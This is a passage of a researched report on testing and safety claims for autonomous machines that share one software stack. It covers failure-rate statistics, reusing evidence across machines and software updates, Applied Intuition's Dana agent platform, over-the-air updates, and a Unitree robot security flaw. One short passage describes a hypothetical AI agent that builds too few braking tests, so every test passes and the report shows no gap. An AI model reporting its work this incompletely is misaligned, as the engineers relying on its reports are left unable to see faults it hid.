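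A combine works in very different conditions from a car. It raises dust, which can hide a person from the camera and reflect the lidar's light as if it were a solid object. Its tyres sink and slip in wet soil, and its weight increases as the grain tank fills. A car simulator that treats the ground as a hard surface would need new physics models for this, and new matched tests in real fields. Weather is hard to test even on roads, and only three of the 235 studies in the review used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray.

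The combine also changes the scene it drives through. A reconstruction from a recording of standing wheat would still show the wheat after the machine had cut it. Ludwig described the same difficulty with construction machines. When a machine moves earth, the model has to account for the change. A driving simulator can usually ignore this problem because cars don't change the road they drive on.

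The biggest difference between simulating a humanoid and simulating a car is contact. In most driving tests, touching another object counts as a failure, so the simulator doesn't need to calculate what happens next in much detail. A humanoid touches the floor with every step and has to grip things to do its work, so small errors in simulated friction or force can decide whether it falls or drops a plate. Soft objects are even harder to simulate. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a simulator of soft toys and rope correctly showed whether a model was getting better or worse during training, but some of its success rates differed from the real ones. The researchers attribute this to remaining errors in appearance and movement, and to the small number of trials.

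Ludwig used motor heat to illustrate how a quantity missing from the simulator can ruin a humanoid's training, though he didn't describe a particular incident. If the simulator doesn't include motor temperature, reinforcement learning won't teach the robot to avoid movements that heat the motors. The robot then performs well in simulation, but the real one overheats and fails. Heat is easy to overlook because a short simulated test can work perfectly without it.

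A rough calculation shows how the problem could escape notice. A motor produces heat at a rate of I²R, where I is the current and R is the electrical resistance. If a robot walking with bent knees draws 30 A through a knee motor with a resistance of 0.1 Ω, the motor produces 90 W of heat. If it takes 300 J to warm the motor by 1°C and no heat escapes, the motor goes from 25°C to 100°C in just over four minutes. A one-minute simulated test would end long before that, so the simulator would need to include temperature and run for longer.

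Once the simulator models temperature, the robot can learn to straighten its legs to reduce motor heating. Lowering the current to 20 A would cut the heat by more than half, to 40 W. One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that a robot working in a freezer shouldn't need to guard against hot motors, so the simulation would have to vary the air temperature too.

Each addition of this kind costs money and needs its own real measurements. Younis said that reproducing reality ever more closely eventually becomes so expensive that it's better to test in the real world. For a combine, that point may come early, because driving through a wet field is simpler than modelling one. But a harvest lasts only a few weeks, so a team that finds a fault at the end may have to wait months to test the repair in a standing crop.

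## How much test evidence a safety claim needs

Even with a good simulator, a vendor has to decide when it has tested a machine enough to let it work without a driver. Ludwig told Latent Space that the basis for this decision has changed over the past decade. Carmakers used to work through fixed lists of tests, such as those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In one test, a child runs out in front of the car, and the car either stops in time or hits the child.

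A trained model can pass such a test ten times and fail the eleventh because the light has changed slightly. Ten passes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 26%. Ludwig's team therefore tries to work out "how many nines" of reliability a system has and the mean time between its failures.

Three nines means 99.9%, but the figure is useful only with a unit, such as miles driven. A car that drives 99.999% of its miles without a crash still crashes once every 100,000 miles on average. For human drivers in the United States, the share of miles driven without a death is just under eight nines (99.999999%).

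### What a run without failures can show

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of none in n hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough hours to make a failure-free run unlikely at any higher rate. Setting the probability equal to 1 − C gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

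At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test has to last about three times the average interval between failures that the tester wants to claim.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reports 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A driving system would have to travel about 272 million miles without a death to show that it does better. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the distance to 303 million miles, though one quarter is a short period to use as a benchmark.

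Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, did this calculation in 2016 with slightly older data and got 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) notes that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If 100 trucks each drove Isuzu's 450 km route once a day, they would take about 27 years to cover 272 million miles.

Even a good system may fail this test. A system ten times as safe as the average US driver would have a 74% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death, and one exactly as safe as that driver would have only a 5% chance. If one death occurred, the vendor would need 431 million miles in total to make the same claim.

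Suppose the target for a combine is at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without one. If a combine works 300 hours a year, that is 10,000 combine-years, or 1,000 machines working for ten years.

Whether the formula is valid also depends on how the hours were collected. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, require similar machines in similar and typical environments, with complete records of failures and operating time. Their example of the difficulty is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. By their rough estimate, it had run for about 50,000 hours before the first incident.

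One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the early hours of use were a poor guide to the later ones. Even if the early hours had been representative, they would have supported only a claim of fewer than six failures per 100,000 hours. Schäbe and Braband give 300,000 failure-free hours as the minimum for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in the general standard IEC 61508.

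### Using what the vendor knew before the test

A vendor already has some evidence about its system before road tests start. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the test results and reduce the distance required. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation in which the required distance falls from 275 million to 69 million miles. But the calculation assumes that the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than the target.

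Such confidence is hard to justify for a large trained model. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that some of that confidence could come from simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle. If these contain no machine learning, engineers can check them with conventional methods.

Bishop and colleagues propose claiming safety for only the next few months instead of the vehicle's lifetime. Suppose earlier tests give 80% confidence that the accident rate is low enough to ignore during a short trial, and the vendor wants a 90% chance of no accident in the next stage. They calculate that each accident-free vehicle-month then justifies three more. The vendor can run one vehicle in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After those 13 vehicle-months without an accident, it can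 run the nine vehicles for another 4.3 months.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. In another of their examples, a small fleet runs for two years without an accident and then grows by ten vehicles a month. The period for which the operator can be 95% confident of no accident drops to 10 months. If the fleet grows by only three vehicles a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

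The method works better for trucks in an open-pit mine than for cars sold to the public, because the trucks do a limited task on a controlled site and their software can stay the same for longer. A quarry operator might therefore get a useful safety claim years before a carmaker using the same stack. However, one accident would remove all the confidence gained this way.

### Adding simulated tests to real ones

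Simulated results can make a small set of real tests more informative if the vendor knows how closely the two agree. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, present a method for doing this, developed mainly at NVIDIA:

1. Drive n real scenarios and measure something in each, such as the closest distance to another vehicle.
2. Rebuild the same scenarios in the simulator and take the same measurement.
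3. Simulate k more scenarios that have no matching real test.
4. Compare the simulated average for the first group with that for the second. If the first group was easier, the real average is probably too favourable, so adjust it. The closer the agreement between simulation and reality, the larger the adjustment.

The benefit is a lower variance, a measure of how much the estimate would change if the team repeated the tests with other scenarios. The new variance, as a fraction of the old one, is

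1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

With very many simulated scenarios, the fraction of real tests a team still needs approaches 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At ρ = 0.9 the fraction is 0.19, so 190 real tests give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without simulation. At ρ = 0.3 it is 0.91, so the team still needs 910.

Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving logs and on a four-legged robot:

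| Measurement | Real tests | Extra simulated tests | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest vehicle, at intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Distance from lane centre, at intersections | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Closest vehicle, on curves | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Distance from lane centre, on curves | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |
| Robot's error in following a commanded speed | 200 | 400 | 0.3% |

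For the closest vehicle at intersections, adding simulation results made the estimate from the 138 real tests as precise as one from 807 real tests alone. The correlations for driving were above 0.9, probably in part because the simulator rebuilt the same recorded scenes. For the robot, the correlation was only 0.07. A small model trained to predict the real result from the simulated one raised it to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%.

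These results concern averages, and Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover rare, severe events. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, the real crash results don't vary, so engineers can't calculate how well they correlate with the simulated ones. The method therefore can't reduce the 3 million hours needed for the combine.

The saving can also be much smaller for accidents than for ordinary performance. For robot arms, Peng and colleagues reported correlations of 0.91 for completing a task and 0.09 for breaking a safety rule. These correlations compare overall rates rather than individual runs, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. But if individual runs had the same correlations, simulation would cut the variance by 83% for task completion and by less than 1% for rule-breaking.

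### Rare events and untested situations

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that when failures are rare, a tester can spend most of the budget on uneventful hours of ordinary testing. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) explains one alternative, importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct the results for how rare those situations really are.

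For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 100,000 km. Engineers simulate 10,000 such events, and 20 end in a collision. The estimated rate is one collision of this type per 50 million km. Ordinary simulated driving would have to cover about a billion kilometres to produce 20 of them.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how often the event occurs. If pedestrians step out twice as often on a new route, the collision rate doubles even with the same software. A vendor that moves from highways to farmyards would need to measure these frequencies again.

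Engineers can also search for scenarios in which the software fails. Applied Intuition's *A Computationally Efficient, Machine Learning-Based Approach to Identify Failure Cases* explains that varying every parameter produces millions of combinations, most of them boring and some unrealistic. The company uses machine learning to find the failing ones with fewer simulations. This helps engineers fix faults, but they can't estimate the failure rate from 50 such failures unless they know how often those scenarios occur.

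The same problem affects claims about scenario coverage, the share of operating conditions that a vendor has tested. Ten conditions with four possible values each make more than a million combinations. A vendor could test 99% of them and miss the few that cause most accidents. A coverage figure is therefore more useful if the vendor also reports the amount of testing and the failure rate for each important condition.

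*CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure probabilities separately for different driving situations. Suppose a truck drives a million kilometres without a failure, but only 10,000 kilometres on snow. At 95% confidence, the full record supports a rate below three failures per million kilometres. The snow record alone supports only a rate below three per 10,000 kilometres, which is 100 times weaker. The full record therefore wouldn't support the same claim for a truck that spent half its time on snow.

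A list of conditions can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. Yuan (2025), in *Solving the Autonomous Trucking Validation Challenge*, calls these cases "unknown-unsafe" and describes how the truck software vendor PlusAI uses simulation to address them. The Good–Turing method can roughly estimate the share of future events that will be of types not yet recorded. If 20 types of event each occurred exactly once among 10,000 recorded events, that share is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. The method doesn't estimate how dangerous those events will be.

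### May truck hours count for a combine?

A vendor with millions of truck hours would like to use them when it sells the same stack to a combine maker. A simple way to give partial credit is

n = n(new) + w · n(old)

where n(new) is the failure-free time on the combine, n(old) is the failure-free time on the trucks, and w is a weight from 0 to 1. The table assumes 2 million failure-free truck hours and the combine target of 3 million.

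| Weight w | Credit for truck hours | Combine hours still needed | Combine-years at 300 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 million | 2.8 million | 9,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 6,700 |
| 1 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 3,300 |

The calculation with a weight of w is valid if the trucks' true failure rate is at least w times the combine's. A vendor that uses a weight of 0.1 is therefore assuming that the combine fails at most ten times as often per hour as the trucks, and it needs a reason to believe this.

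The vendor could support such a limit by showing that both machines run the same software version with the same sensors, at similar speeds and near similar numbers of people. It could also compare events that are more frequent than injuries, such as late detections of a person, over a few thousand hours on each machine. If the combine had three times as many late detections per hour, a weight of about a third might be reasonable for that kind of failure, but not for others. The ratio for injuries could still differ from the ratio for late detections.

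If the combine can fail in a way that the trucks can't, the truck record can't be used to bound how often that failure happens, so w is zero. Highway trucks, for example, never encounter a person hidden in standing wheat, and they have no cutting header that could injure one.

The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, but the evidence from the older rocket didn't apply to the new one. Schäbe and Braband recount that engineers reduced testing because the unit had already proved itself. The software left some variables unprotected because engineers believed their values were physically limited or had a large margin. Ariane 5 accelerated faster sideways than Ariane 4, and its main and backup computers both crashed on its first flight in 1996.

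Truck hours may count fully for the parts that trucks and combines share, such as the operating layer, but this saves less combine testing than one might expect. Even if the truck hours proved that the operating layer never fails, the combine's own faults, such as failing to detect a person in the crop, would still have to stay below one per million hours. Showing this from operation alone would still take 3 million combine hours. The vendor can reduce those hours only with other evidence about these faults, for example by placing dummies in a field and testing the dangerous situation hundreds of times a day.

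The formula also gives an absurd result if the vendor has enough truck hours. With 30 million truck hours and a weight of 0.1, the vendor would need no combine testing. The formula wrongly treats the weight as certain. If there is a 10% chance that the truck record is irrelevant to combines, more truck hours don't remove that chance.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, include this uncertainty in their calculation. Their example is a self-driving vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident for each season that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor needs to support a weaker claim, that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios.

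After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, a weight of 0.12. The benefit then levels off, so 10,000 winter scenarios would count for less than 1,200 summer ones.

A weight of 0.12 is low for the same vehicle on the same roads in what is probably an easier season. Moving from a truck to a combine changes the machine, the surroundings and the task, and the assessor has no obvious reason to think the new job is easier. The figure depends on the assumptions in this example, so it isn't a rule for other cases, but a vendor that claimed 0.5 for a combine would need to justify it thoroughly.

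The old records must also be detailed enough to distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that made 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. It shows that if the log records only the total of four failures, even an analysis that looks cautious can give a dangerously optimistic result. The distinction matters even more across different machines, because an unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision on a highway but may only waste time in an empty field.

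### What an update does to earlier evidence

A software update raises the same problem on a single type of machine, because the earlier hours were logged on different software. Schäbe and Braband say engineers usually have to treat a component as a different one after a bug fix. Applied Intuition's *Overcoming Rigorous Verification Challenges in Autonomous Systems Development* describes software versions and hardware configurations as constantly changing during development.

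Suppose each version runs for h failure-free hours before the next replaces it, and each update preserves a fraction w of the earlier evidence. The total is then

h + wh + w²h + … = h / (1 − w)

If 1,000 trucks each drive 300 hours a month and get an update every month, h is 300,000. If each update preserves 80% of the evidence (w = 0.8), the total can't exceed 1.5 million hours, however long the trucks drive. It could approach 3 million only if each update preserved 90%. A complete change of technology, which Ludwig says happens about every two years at Applied Intuition, could reduce w to nearly zero.

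A vendor will usually argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If this is certain, the old version's failure-free hours can count in full, and Bishop and colleagues say any error in the result will be on the side of caution. But they warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall without clearly improving.

A small doubt about whether a new system is at least as reliable as the old one can greatly increase the number of tests a safety claim needs. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares a cautious calculation with the simple zero-failure formula at 99% confidence. In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse and wants to claim about one failure in 9,000 uses. The cautious calculation requires 100,000 failure-free tests,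 while the simple formula requires about 40,000. In another example, the assessor is nearly certain of the improvement and wants to claim one failure in 38,000 uses. The cautious calculation again requires 100,000 tests, while the simple formula requires 175,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a seemingly cautious way of assessing an update gives an optimistic answer. An assessor who is certain that the new version is better might start with the old version's estimated reliability and then add the new version's tests. The result is optimistic because the update may have replaced obvious faults with rarer ones, which makes the system safer but its remaining faults harder to find by testing.

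An assessor can begin by assuming that nothing has changed and all the earlier test hours count. If the hours are still too few, the claim is certainly too strong. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety specialists, accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but finds it useful.

### What vendors have published

No vendor appears to have published the figures needed for such a calculation across machine types. These would include the failure-free hours and number of dangerous failures for each machine, software version and set of operating conditions, and a justified weight for evidence from other machines. Applied Intuition (2025) describes how it turns fleet recordings into simulated tests of its own driving system, but this description doesn't establish a failure rate.

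PlusAI's evidence concerns only trucks. Yuan writes that PlusAI's system draws on "millions of miles" of real driving data, but does not describe them as failure-free tests of one version. Even if five million of those miles were failure-free tests of one version, they would support only a claim of fewer than 60 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 55 times the US average.

Isuzu's trucks could provide useful data, but a crash-free record with a safety driver on board shows only how safe the software and the driver are together. Estimating how safe the trucks would be without the driver would require Applied Intuition to publish how often the driver took over and what would probably have happened if the driver hadn't. Regulators may not be pressing for this. Ludwig said governments generally aren't asking for statistical validation, and that his company is teaching them how it thinks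 they should judge when a driverless system is safe enough.

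## Development tools, releases and updates across many machines

Testing never finds every fault, so a vendor collects recordings from its machines after they go into service. It uses the recordings to train and test a better model, then installs that model on the machines, which supply more recordings. When several kinds of machine share a software stack, they also share much of this loop.

### From one false alarm to a new release

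Suppose a driverless quarry truck brakes hard for a cloud of dust. The vendor wants to fix this, but its highway trucks and combines run the same core software. The table shows which work the vendor could plausibly do once and which it would have to repeat for each machine.

| Step | Once for all machines | Separately for each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Collect recordings | File formats, time stamps, upload software | Sensor positions, permission to use the data |
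| Select and label | Search tools, labels such as "person" and "dust" | Labels such as "standing crop" and "edge of haul road" |
| Train | Recognising people and weather | Steering, braking and the machine's own task |
| Test | Simulator and scoring software | Vehicle physics, scenarios and pass marks |
| Approve | Checklist and record of results | The decision to release |
| Install | Download, authenticity check, return to the old version | Build for each chip, safe moment to install |
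| Monitor | Format of fault reports | What counts as abnormal, such as very hard braking |
| Feed back | Library of past failures | Which failures matter for this machine |

Applied Intuition advertises a loop in which its tools turn fleet recordings into labelled segments for training, simulation and evaluation, and each stage produces measurements for the next round. The company says this makes the machines continuously better and safer, but that depends on which recordings it collects and whether what is learned from one machine applies to the others.

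No fleet can send everything it records. A truck with eight cameras that each produce 10 megabits a second records 36 GB an hour. A thousand such trucks working ten hours a day would record a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in about three days. Software on the truck therefore has to select events to send, such as hard braking or a driver taking over.

The dust cloud would trigger a recording because the truck braked. If the truck failed to notice a person but happened not to hit them, its commands would look normal. To find such cases, the vendor also needs randomly chosen recordings, which it can check with a larger, slower model in a data centre. Applied Intuition's tools can also run on "air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks. A military customer might insist on this, in which case its recordings may never join the common pool.

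A correction for one machine can be dangerous on another. If the model is trained to treat quarry dust as harmless, a combine using it may drive into a dust cloud with a person inside. The vendor could release the new model for the quarry truck and keep the old one on the combine, but its engineers would then have to maintain two models and test the next repair on both. If this happens often, the shared stack gradually splits into several, and much of the saving from sharing disappears.

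### Dana: asking an AI agent to run the loop

In July 2026 Applied Intuition launched Dana, which lets AI agents operate its development tools. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with other software. The company's *Introducing Dana* (2026) describes a three-stage process in which developers find or upload sensor data, Dana runs up to millions of simulation and evaluation jobs on it, and agents compare the results, identify failures and help decide what to do next. The product page, *Dana The Agentic Platform for Physical AI*, advertises the same platform for cars, trucks, mines, farms, military machines and humanoids, and for monitoring fleets in service.

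Albergotti describes a demonstration in which a product manager typed "Show me a segment set" into a chat window and Dana brought up labelled camera footage from Stuttgart, Tokyo and San Francisco. A user can also ask for a snowy day, and Dana redraws the scene in snow for every camera on the car. It can add simulated drivers that have learned to be difficult, such as by cutting off the test vehicle.

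The most detailed example is automatic emergency braking. Engineers at carmakers used to read the whole handbook of the New Car Assessment Program, a safety rating scheme, then write and run the tests for its dozens of requirements themselves. Dana can now do the simulated testing and grade the braking system. Dana's report lists the situations in which the car didn't stop in time and suggests what to fix.

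This could save engineers a lot of tedious work, but the grade depends on the quality of the tests. Applied Intuition says Dana can also read and evaluate requirements. If a handbook calls for tests at up to 60 km/h and the agent creates them only up to 50 km/h, the car could pass every test, and the list of failed tests wouldn't show that some tests were missing.

Isuzu and Komatsu had early access to Dana, and Isuzu uses it in developing its Level 4 trucks. In the launch announcement, executives of both companies praised its speed but gave no figures. Applied Intuition says that Dana has cut critical phases of vehicle development from months to days "in some cases", but doesn't identify the cases. It says it has used Dana internally since 2025, while Albergotti, writing in July 2026, put the period of internal use at over four months. Nissan will also use the company's AI development tools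 and vehicle operating system, as Applied Intuition (2026) announced in October.

Dana is at first mainly for large companies, but Applied Intuition wants to open it to individuals with almost no technical background. Younis gave the example of a teenager who wants to build a self-driving lawnmower. He said this would take five to eight engineers today, and that the company wants to reduce that to "virtually one person". That person would still need to know which dangers to test, including some that a car handbook won't cover, such as whether the mower detects a child lying in long grass.

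### When a tool hides a fault

A simulator that overestimates a truck's brakes can pass a truck that would hit a pedestrian. As itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains, an error in a development tool can either put a fault into the product or keep engineers from finding one that is already there. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, therefore requires engineers to assess their tools. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* gives the two ratings they use:

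- **Tool impact (TI).** A tool gets TI1 if engineers can argue that its errors could neither cause nor hide a safety fault. Every other tool gets TI2.
- **Tool error detection (TD).** This is the confidence that someone or something will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 anything lower.

Together they determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
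|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL2 and TCL3 tools need formal qualification, but TCL1 tools do not, according to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*. Qualification means producing evidence that the tool is trustworthy enough for its purpose, for example by testing the tool itself.

Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 26262* describes a tool that measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. To meet the safety requirement, the tests must cover every branch, meaning every path the program can take at a decision. The tool sometimes fails to measure part of the code and omits it from the report without a warning. If it overlooks 50 of a program's 1,000 branches, it could report 950 out of 950, or 100%. The tool's impact is TI2 because it can hide a gap in testing. An inexperienced user might not notice the omission, so the tool's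 error detection might be TD2, which would make it a TCL2 tool.

By the same reasoning, a tool that grades emergency braking would be TI2, since a wrong pass could hide a fault. Its TD rating would depend on how the carmaker uses the grade. If engineers check the list of scenarios against the handbook and repeat a good sample of the tests on a track, they may be able to argue for TD1, and the tool would need no qualification. If they accept the report without these checks, TD3 is more realistic. If people with little technical background can use the tool, its errors are harder to catch, so it would have to be more trustworthy.

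Frequent changes to the tool add to the difficulty, because engineers assess a particular version for a particular use. Applied Intuition says its engineers now deploy software five to ten times a day on average, up from once every few weeks. It also rebuilt much of the core of its autonomy tools in six months using Dana. The company doesn't say how many of these changes reach the tools that customers use for safety evidence. Customers that need such evidence should keep one version of the tool for the whole test programme, or check what changed before relying on the next one.

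ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, so makers of combines and mining machines follow other standards. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) reported that safety standards had no common approach to qualifying tools. If that is still true, a vendor may have to justify the same simulator separately for different industries.

Ludwig told Latent Space that human validation is "100% key" for safety-critical systems and that nobody would trust their life to AI-written software that people hadn't checked very carefully. He said the challenge now is to find the appropriate level of checking. He was talking about code, not Dana's test reports.

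Applied Intuition promises that every result from Dana is traceable, and International Mining's *Applied Intuition launches Dana agentic platform for physical AI* (2026) also mentions "governance". Traceability lets an engineer see which recordings and software produced a grade, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks. Neither account mentions a step where a person must approve a result before work continues. Ludwig also said that faults become harder to find as models improve, so a reviewer may have more reports to read and rarer faults to look for.

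### Installing an update and undoing it

Ludwig said that most vehicle makers rarely update their software, and that those that do often replace only one part, such as the screen software. Owners have to visit a dealer for updates to critical systems. He said Applied Intuition's operating system can reliably update any system in the vehicle, and that this may be the company's most useful contribution to the industry.

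A failed update can "brick" a device, leaving it unable to work. The owner of a bricked phone can often reinstall the software at home or take it to a shop. A bricked combine needs a technician to come to the field, perhaps in the middle of a short harvest, and a bricked haul truck could block the only road out of a quarry. A fault that appears while the machine is moving is even worse.

One common way to reduce the risk is to keep two copies of the software:

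1. While the machine works, it downloads the new version into spare memory and checks that it is complete and comes from the vendor.
2. Once the machine is safely parked, it restarts with the new version.
3. The new version tests itself, for example by checking that every sensor and the brake controller respond.
4. If a test fails, the machine restarts with the old version, which is still in memory.

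This protects against a damaged download or a version that won't start, but not against a fault that appears an hour later on a highway. In October 2025, some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, suddenly lost power while driving after Jeep sent out an update for the infotainment system, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The manufacturer explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) that the new software could cause incomplete communication between the module that connects the car to the outside world and the processor that controls the hybrid drive, and so make the processor reset itself.

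By the following Tuesday, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer recalled 24,238 vehicles and knew of no accidents or injuries. A change to a screen's software can thus stop a car if the screen exchanges messages with the systems that drive the car. Applied Intuition says Dana can speed up changes that look even more harmless, such as a personalised sequence of welcome lights. This change can involve several of the car's computers, and the company says one person can sometimes now complete it in an afternoon. The work includes tests on a rig and in a real vehicle, which the Jeep case shows are needed.

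Undoing the Jeep update restored normal operation. Undoing it was safe because the update hadn't repaired anything critical, according to The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes*. If the update had repaired a brake fault, undoing it would have brought the fault back, and the manufacturer would have had to choose between two defective versions.

In a staged release, the vendor installs the update on a few machines, waits, and then installs it on more. More than 200 complaints from 24,238 Jeeps is a rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, a first stage of 500 vehicles would have produced about four complaints in the same few days, probably enough to stop the release.

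Staging is much less effective at catching rare faults. By the earlier formula for failure-free hours, thirty trucks that each drive 100 hours have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 100,000 hours. The first group also has to include every type of machine, because thirty highway trucks would show almost nothing about how the update behaves on a combine.

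A vendor also has to know which software each machine runs. Six machine types, three chips and four sets of sensors allow 72 combinations, and 144 if some machines still have the previous software version. Many won't exist, but the vendor has to test those that do. The record for each machine should also include other firms' software. If the supplier of the brake controller changes the controller's response time, the autonomy software may no longer brake early enough, even though the vendor changed nothing. Good records also make it easier to find the machines with a known fault. Jeep's manufacturer used its update records to identify the vehicles it had to recall.

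### One defect in many machines

Suppose five types of machine each have a 1% chance of a serious software defect in a given year. The chance that all five have one in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, if each type runs its own independent stack, but 1% if they share one stack and every defect affects all of them.

| Machine types with a defect in one year | Five independent stacks | One shared stack |
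|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 99% |
| One | 4.8% | 0% |
| Two to four | 0.1% | 0% |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Average number of types | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average is the same, and the shared stack has more years without any defect, but its bad years are much worse. If only the combines stop, trucks can still deliver food and quarries can still work. If everything stops together, operators can't use other machines instead, and the vendor has to deal with all its customers at once.

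Real stacks lie between these extremes. If 30% of each machine's risk comes from the shared layers and the rest from machine-specific parts such as braking and sensors, the chance that all five have a defect in the same year is about 0.3%.

Separate stacks are rarely fully independent. They may use the same chip, open-source code or simulator. If an error in a shared simulator had a 0.1% yearly chance of hiding a serious defect in all five stacks, that probability would be ten million times the 10⁻¹⁰ in the table. By Applied Intuition's own count, most large carmakers outside China use its tools, so an error in those tools could affect even firms that write their own driving software.

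Sharing a stack also exposes defects sooner. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours takes ten months on average to appear in a fleet that works 10,000 hours a month, but only two months in five such fleets combined. Suppose the first failure reveals the defect and the vendor immediately stops or repairs every affected machine. Five independent stacks would then together average 0.05 failures a year, because each has its own defects. The shared stack would average 0.01, because one failure is enough to protect all five fleets. If the repair takes months, failures continue in every fleet and the relative advantage shrinks.

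Remote updates can make the repair itself fast. General Motors recalled almost 70,000 electric Chevrolets and Cadillacs for a software fault that could cause brake failures, and its remedy was a remote update, according to TechRadar's *General Motors issues recall for almost 70,000 EVs from Chevrolet and Cadillac*.

But a warning from one machine helps the others only if engineers recognise that it applies to them. Carscoops' *21,000 Toyota And Subaru EVs Recalled* (2026) describes how Toyota missed such a warning. In 2025, while developing a plug-in hybrid, Toyota found that two circuits in a battery controller could overwrite each other's data, but it concluded that its electric cars were safe because they operate differently. In April 2026 a planned review of remote diagnostic data suggested otherwise, and tests confirmed that the electric cars could lose drive power, for instance when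 a low battery put extra load on the processor. The recall covered 20,991 cars sold as Toyotas, Lexuses and Subarus. Toyota knew of only one related US warranty claim, so the fleet data helped it find the fault early, but testing the electric cars properly in 2025 might have avoided the recall.

### A security flaw common to Unitree's robots

A defect in shared code can affect machines with very different bodies. In September 2025 two security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, all Unitree models use software derived from the same code.

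IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that an attacker within radio range could take complete control of a robot. Researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby and that an attacker could block later software updates. The vendor might then be unable to repair an infected robot remotely.

Unitree was slow to repair the flaw. The researchers first contacted the company in May and said it stopped replying in July. On September 29, nine days after they made the flaw public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". Because the four affected models shared software, Unitree could repair them all with much the same work, but this helped customers little while the company wasn't acting on the warning.

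*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, adds that an older model, the Go1, had a security problem several years earlier, and that Unitree hasn't consistently carried improvements from one generation to the next. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported new flaws in the G1 EDU. Unitree had fixed part of the problem in July, but no software version was confirmed to fix the rest.

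### Tractors that lost their position

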